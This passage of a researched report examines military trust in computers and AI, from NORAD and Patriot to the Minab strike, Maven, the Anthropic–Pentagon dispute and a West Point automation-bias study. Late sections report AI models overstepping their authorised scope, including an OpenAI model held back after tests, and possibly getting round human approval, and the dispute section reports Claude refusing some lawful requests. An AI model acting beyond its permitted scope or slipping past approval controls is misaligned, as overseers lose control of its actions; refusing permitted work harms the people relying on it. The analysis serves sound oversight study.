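In September Bloomberg published a longer investigation, for which it spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. They said the Pentagon's investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. Target lists that used to take hours to prepare had taken minutes. According to Zee News, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or any gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed a failure in its software. After the strike, Palantir added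 a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. If staff wrongly believed that Maven checked the age of its data, they trusted it too much even though it worked as Palantir intended. Users at Central Command may have misjudged what the engineers had built, whereas in 1991 Army officials misjudged how long soldiers ran the Patriot computer.

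A third account is harder to reconcile with the others. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, staff overrode a correct computer warning, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Both explanations could be true if the alerts came from a different program, or if some people ignored them while others assumed that no warning meant no problem. The unpublished report may settle this.

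No public evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but it does not establish that the school was one of them. The wrong database entry was years old, and staff working by hand could have used it too.

But a staff working by hand would probably have attacked fewer places and had more time to examine each one. If one database entry in 200 is out of date, a list of 1,000 targets will contain about five outdated entries, while a list of 100 will often contain none. AI can therefore increase the number of wrong strikes even if each strike is no more likely to be wrong.

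A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission reached the same conclusion about a strike at Lamerd. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, as having achieved nothing. An attack can be indiscriminate without AI having played any part in it.

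On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). They worried that AI leaves people less time to intervene. According to officials, people approved the Minab strike but had little time, which fits that worry. However, the testimony does not establish what went wrong at the school.

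### Targeting software in Gaza

Israel's army has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected fighters. Early reports said Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think this was probably wrong. They think the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

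An example with invented numbers shows why that level matters. Suppose a program gives 1,000 men a 90 percent chance of being fighters and another 1,000 a 60 percent chance, and both estimates are accurate. A commander who accepts only the first group puts about 100 civilians on the list. With the same software, a commander who accepts both groups puts about 500 civilians on it.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders deserve more of the blame and the software less. But their correction is only a footnote, and whether the threshold was high or low doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the names. The reports are good evidence that software recommended targets, but much weaker evidence of what people did with the recommendations.

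### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers are too quick to believe a computer. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a survey for a little course credit, and 236 finished it. They compared these cadets with the 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults from nine countries.

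Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

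The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer. The researchers defined automation bias as following wrong AI advice and algorithm aversion as rejecting correct AI advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Automation bias, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Automation bias when the AI was wrong, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
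| Algorithm aversion, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures are higher because they leave out the rounds with correct advice, where nobody could make this mistake. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and knowledge of it. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

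This is evidence against the idea that soldiers accept whatever a computer recommends. The cadets also seem to have focused on the right thing, which was how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. The public barely distinguished tested advisers from untested ones. In surveys, the cadets were more excited about AI than the public but also more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to think it more accurate than people.

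The aversion figures are high but hard to interpret. About half the advice was correct, so 44.4 percent of all rounds is nearly nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. Given their practice scores, most cadets probably already had the right answer in those rounds, so the figure seems to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with. The researchers warn that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

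The comparison between the cadets and the public also has problems. The public got 52 percent right in practice, when guessing would give 50, so many may have followed advice because they could not identify the aircraft. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and 72 percent of the cadets were male, compared with 43 percent of the public. Even if the difference is real, the study cannot show whether West Point trains people to be careful or attracts people who already are.

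Its most important limit for a case like Minab is that it could measure only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the computer gave no warning. If Central Command's staff assumed that Maven would have flagged a stale record, they made an error of omission.

Earlier experiments are more worrying. In their 2022 survey, published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew the most were better calibrated. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but in the new study knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' adviser was wrong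 half the time. An officer who has seen Maven give correct results for months may check it less, as Patriot crews apparently did with their system. The airline pilots who believed a false fire warning in a simulator were also trained professionals.

People do sometimes reject good information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. Their account overstates what Aegis did. The system had the correct altitude, but nobody had claimed it could recognise types of aircraft.

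### Who decides that a model is reliable enough?

The researchers told the cadets how well tested their adviser was. With a real system, somebody has to judge that, and in 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers went to court in a dispute that was partly about who should.

According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Talks over the terms of use broke down the following winter. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that the best current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). It objected to mass surveillance on privacy grounds, which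 would still apply if the models were more reliable.

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Its officials argued that commanders could not depend on a model that might refuse a lawful task during an operation. According to the court record, Claude refused some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic later resolved these problems.

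Anthropic took reliability to mean that Claude would choose the right target, while the Pentagon took it to mean that Claude would do what it was told. A model that attacked everything on a target list would meet the Pentagon's definition even if the list included a school.

Anthropic and the Pentagon each had some claim to judge whether Claude was ready to fire weapons alone. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and has seen more of its failures than any customer. The Pentagon knows how it would use the model, can test it in secret operations that a supplier may never hear about, and answers to elected officials. Neither is impartial, since Anthropic has a reputation to protect and a military can badly overrate a machine it has already bought, as the Army did with Patriot in 1991. The Pentagon wanted to make the decision itself, even though Anthropic, unusually for a seller, was advising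 it to trust the product less. The Pentagon's request for permission does not show that it thought Claude was ready.

In March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Contractors then had to certify that they were not using Claude in their work for the military. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

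In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on one of them and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). She found that the government wanted to punish the company for criticising it and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its own model.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that this law did not require a bad motive. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic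 could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use, but the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Her point is strong because a customer who knows a product's limits in advance can plan around them or buy something else. The majority's best answer is that a model already built into military systems takes months to replace. Neither ruling decided whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets.

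Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

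The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, but by September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models within weeks, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". In the same interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits would be much wider than the two Anthropic had defended in public, and they are hard to reconcile with the use of Claude in Maven during the war.

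## Explanations of the pattern, and the case against it

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how far to trust one language model, but people have had similar arguments about military computers since SAGE. Several scholars have tried to explain why supporters of these machines so often expected too much. The sociologist Charles Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan studied how organisations run dangerous systems. The historian Paul Edwards looked at Cold War politics, and Michael Horowitz looked at how trust in a new technology changes over time. Another explanation may simply be that big promises attract money. A sceptic could answer that there is no pattern to explain, because people remember the failures and forget the rest.

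### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow began studying accidents in 1979, after the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He came to think that two features make serious accidents unavoidable in some systems. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, where each event follows so directly from the last that nobody has time to step in. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and the trouble spreads. Such accidents can be very rare, but he called them normal because they come from the structure of the system.

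In one example from his book, reproduced in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a tanker scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be beside the pump room. Oil seeped in, became runnier in the heat and leaked past a seal into the engine room, where the vapour exploded. The crew then sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil.

NORAD's false alerts of June 1980 began in a similar way, with a failed chip, test messages that looked like real warnings, and no display showing what NORAD was sending out. Perrow compared the missing display to Three Mile Island, where the operators knew what the automatic system had told a valve to do but not what the valve had done. The test messages were a safety measure, but without them the failed chip could not have raised an alarm while nothing was happening.

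But the trouble at NORAD did not spread far, because the rest of the system was loosely coupled. Officers had time and other ways to check the warning. Perrow thought they had probably worked out their responses quite well, because they dealt with so many odd signals, including flocks of birds. His theory therefore predicts the most danger where planners remove that time and those checks, as Garwin's predetermined launch would have done.

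The theory also fits the Vincennes, where several small problems combined and the crew had only minutes to sort them out. It does not fit the Patriot failure at Dhahran, because the Army already had the Israeli data and did not work out what they implied. Perrow excludes such accidents. He does not even count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because he blames them on bad management. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and is too vague about which ones. The military cases support his objection that the category is very small.

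### Sagan on nuclear weapons

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) applied Perrow's idea to American nuclear weapons and compared it with high reliability theory, the more optimistic view that a well-run organisation can operate a hazardous technology extremely safely. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the methods, including backup channels, constant practice, learning from near misses and giving authority to the people closest to a problem. Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* (2014) reproduces Sagan's comparison of the two theories. The table sets part of that comparison beside events at NORAD in 1979 and 1980.

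| | High reliability theory | Normal accidents theory | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | They make a reliable system out of unreliable parts | They add complexity and encourage risk-taking | Separate sensor data exposed the false numbers, but messages meant to test the lines had carried them |
| Practice | Training and constant operation keep people reliable | Nobody can train for what nobody has imagined | Officers held thousands of conferences, but some procedures went wrong once they knew the alarm was false |
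| Learning | Organisations learn by trial and error | Blame and faulty reporting prevent learning | Engineers added error checks, but only after false alerts had occurred |

Sagan sided with the pessimists. He gives three reasons in the abstract of *Limits of safety*: backup devices create hidden ways for several parts to fail together, one failure quickly leads to others, and people's narrow interests stop organisations from learning. Borrie gives an example of these narrow interests. In the 1970s, the Air Force resisted extra safety devices for nuclear warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

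This is good evidence about the Air Force, but it is an odd extension of Perrow's theory. The theory attributes accidents to interactions nobody could foresee, whereas an organisation that turns down a known safety device is making a deliberate choice. Hopkins argues that adding interests and power to the theory replaces it with a different one.

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) points out that Sagan wrote about June 1980 without the documents the National Security Archive has since collected. Harold Brown's memos from that summer support both sides, because they record his weaker confidence in the computers and how quickly the officers recognised that the warning was false.

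Some engineers also criticise high reliability theory. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that its conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems and that engineers should analyse the system as a whole.

### Edwards's closed world

Perrow and Sagan explain why confident people have accidents, but not why anyone believed that a computer could manage a battle. Edwards tries to explain that belief. In 1947 President Truman promised to support anti-communist forces around the world, a policy that became known as containment. In *Eindämmung*, Edwards treats "containment" as a metaphor for a closed space that American military power surrounds and seals off. People who imagine a conflict this way can easily believe that they could watch and control all of it from a command centre.

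In *The closed world*, Edwards follows this belief from SAGE through RAND's studies of nuclear strategy to the sensors and computers of the Vietnam War. He also thinks that military money shaped American computing and that computers, in turn, made the closed world seem more real. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, he links the closed world to the "microworlds" of simulation and early AI, small artificial settings that contain only what a programmer has put there.

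If Edwards is right, these systems should fail because of things their designers left out of the model. Many did, and the omissions included the moon over Thule and the freedom of the North Vietnamese to decide when to attack. His account also helps explain why DARPA's planners thought they could scale up from a laboratory corridor to open country.

Edwards's account explains cases outside the United States or after the Cold War less well. The KGB's RYAN model was at least as ambitious as the American projects, and staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect old intelligence 35 years after the Cold War ended. Edwards could reply that the Soviets had their own closed world and that the American one outlived the Soviet Union. That may be true, but the more countries and decades the idea covers, the less it depends on containment.

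Not everyone inside the closed world believed in it either. Paul Edwards says in a talk, summarized in the Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards*, that SAGE came from academic scientists and engineers rather than from military needs. Those scientists' first report was fairly cautious.

### Who gains from a large promise?

Incentives could explain the pattern even if people did not share a worldview. If incentives are the cause, claims should be largest when someone is deciding whether to pay for a machine, and more modest when the person making them will be held responsible for the results. Strategic Computing is the clearest example, because DARPA promised particular machines mainly to get Congress to fund the program.

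Incentives can also distort the record afterwards. A new office director at DARPA decided to stop paying for Roland and Shiman's history of the programme. As Roland tells it, the director thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash, while DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against the agency.

However, Roland did not think DARPA's people were dishonest. Most of the programme's veterans believed they had made a historic contribution, and as far as he could tell they never lied to him. So funding may lead to overconfidence mainly by selecting optimists. If ten researchers sincerely disagree about how soon a vehicle will drive itself, and the agency funds the two most optimistic, the programme will be overconfident even though nobody has exaggerated.

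Critics have interests too, as General Mickelsen did when he criticized SAGE, but that doesn't make them wrong. Incentives explain overconfidence among the people who bought and sold these machines much better than among those who operated them. In 2003, for example, Patriot crews had nothing to gain from believing that a British Tornado was a missile.

### Horowitz's three stages

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes three stages of trust in a new technology. At first, people trust it too much and stop looking for its mistakes. After some disappointments, they trust it too little, even though it is improving. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance.

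For the first stage, he cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. People monitoring a system without an automated aid did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and they followed its advice even when completely accurate instruments showed it was wrong. For the second, he describes Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready. In a more recent survey, soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities for air support.

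Unlike the other explanations, this one predicts that people will underestimate computers as well as overestimate them. DARPA underestimated them in 1976, when it gave up on speech recognition too early. Horowitz also expects people who know more about AI to judge it better, but the results for the West Point cadets only partly support this.

Horowitz's account is weaker on what happens after long experience. The Army had used Patriot in combat in 1991, but Horowitz himself cites the shootdowns of 2003 as an example of too much trust. Success may make people less careful, so that they can again come to trust a system more than its performance justifies. Horowitz admits that the model is only notional and that accidents can return a technology to an earlier stage. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a period of hype. With so many exceptions, it is hard to say which stage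 a new technology is in, even though the stages are easy to fit to a technology's past.

He predicts more specifically that the risk is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough about an algorithm to deploy it before its safety problems are solved. Very fast progress might solve those problems, and very slow progress would discourage anyone from using the algorithm. He also thinks a little too much distrust could help in detecting missile attacks, because it keeps officers looking for errors.

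### Do people only remember the failures?

All these explanations assume a pattern that may not exist. Historians write about the night the moon set off an alarm but not about the nights when the radar worked, so a collection of cases in which computers fell short of expectations cannot show how often that happens.

Figures in The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* support this objection. By those figures, only about one in 770 NORAD conferences in 1979 and early 1980 reached the level that people still write about.

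Computers were not the main cause of the best-known nuclear close calls. Of the 13 incidents in a Chatham House list that Borrie reproduces, only three came from a false report by a warning system's computers or satellites. A fourth occurred in 1995, when Russian officers misidentified a research rocket. Most of the others involved escalating conflicts or misunderstandings between people.

But Andrew Bennett notes that the known close calls are an incomplete and biased sample because governments keep many records secret, and he presumes the real number is higher. The public may therefore hear too little about the most embarrassing failures as well as the routine successes.

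People caught every false nuclear alert in time. Tertrais (2017), in *On the brink*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and argues that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and the world was never very close to nuclear war. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, stresses that no false alarm in 50 years led to a loss, which she attributes mostly to conservatism. Chatham House gives more credit to luck and to individuals who disobeyed the rules. Tertrais and Leveson seem closer to the truth about the computer alarms, because the officers of 1980 mostly followed their procedures and Petrov did report the alarm, though he called it false.

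The good record is still weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each of Tertrais's 12 technical incidents had a 22 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through all of them would be 0.78^12, or about 5 percent. So the absence of war rules out only very high risks per incident. The officers' minute-by-minute actions are better evidence that the risk was low. Sagan wanted people who claim that nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever to prove it, instead of pointing to an imperfect safety record.

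Distrusting computers can also kill people. The automatic gun on the USS Stark might have saved some of its crew if it had fired, and the crew of the Vincennes believed each other instead of the ship's computer, which was correct. Without computers, nuclear forces would be slower, and Borning pointed out that the systems for verifying arms control agreements depend on computers too.

Many of the old predictions eventually came true. Vehicles drove themselves across the desert and programs flew fighters, so a defender could argue that DARPA was wrong only about the date. But the date was part of the promise, and a defence plan that needed a machine in 1992 could not use one that worked in 2005. The planners were also wrong about the method, since the later programs learned from examples instead of using thousands of rules. Bad timing also doesn't explain Patriot's clock error or the false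 twos in NORAD's missile counts. Those systems were already in use, and their users overestimated how reliably they worked.

### What the gains of 2025 and 2026 change

Predictions that machines will be unable to do something have a poor recent record. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a figure of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the most that METR's tasks can reliably measure. The decades that DARPA's promised capabilities took to arrive are therefore a poor reason to dismiss a capability promised today.

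These figures measure what a model can do. A model that succeeds half the time may be very useful for writing software, where someone can test the result and try again, but a warning system with that record would be worthless. A military user also needs to know how reliably the model stays within its limits, such as using only the computers it has permission to use, even when breaking them would help it finish the job.

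In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This does not mean the model was incapable, because a model can be good at a task and still take unauthorised actions while doing it.

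More capability can make this problem worse. In a hypothetical example, a model that oversteps its limits on average once in every 100 hours of work will do so in about 1 percent of one-hour tasks but in about 15 percent of 16-hour tasks, even though it is no less reliable per hour.

This differs from most of the earlier failures. NORAD's chip and Patriot's clock gave people wrong information, but neither could perform a task it had not been assigned. Keeping a human in the loop works only if the system cannot act without approval. If a model sometimes finds a way around that restriction, engineers have to enforce it outside the model, for example by not connecting the model to the weapons.

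OpenAI's decision is also evidence against a simple version of the incentives explanation. The company had obvious commercial reasons to release the model, but it ran tests, found a problem and held the model back. It avoided what Horowitz considers the greatest danger, deploying a system before solving such problems. A military at war might find it harder to wait.

A few good test results would not settle the matter either. By the same arithmetic as for the nuclear incidents, a model that never oversteps in 12 tests may still do so 22 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests with no violations. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and nobody can arrange a realistic test of a nuclear war, as Parnas argued about missile defence.
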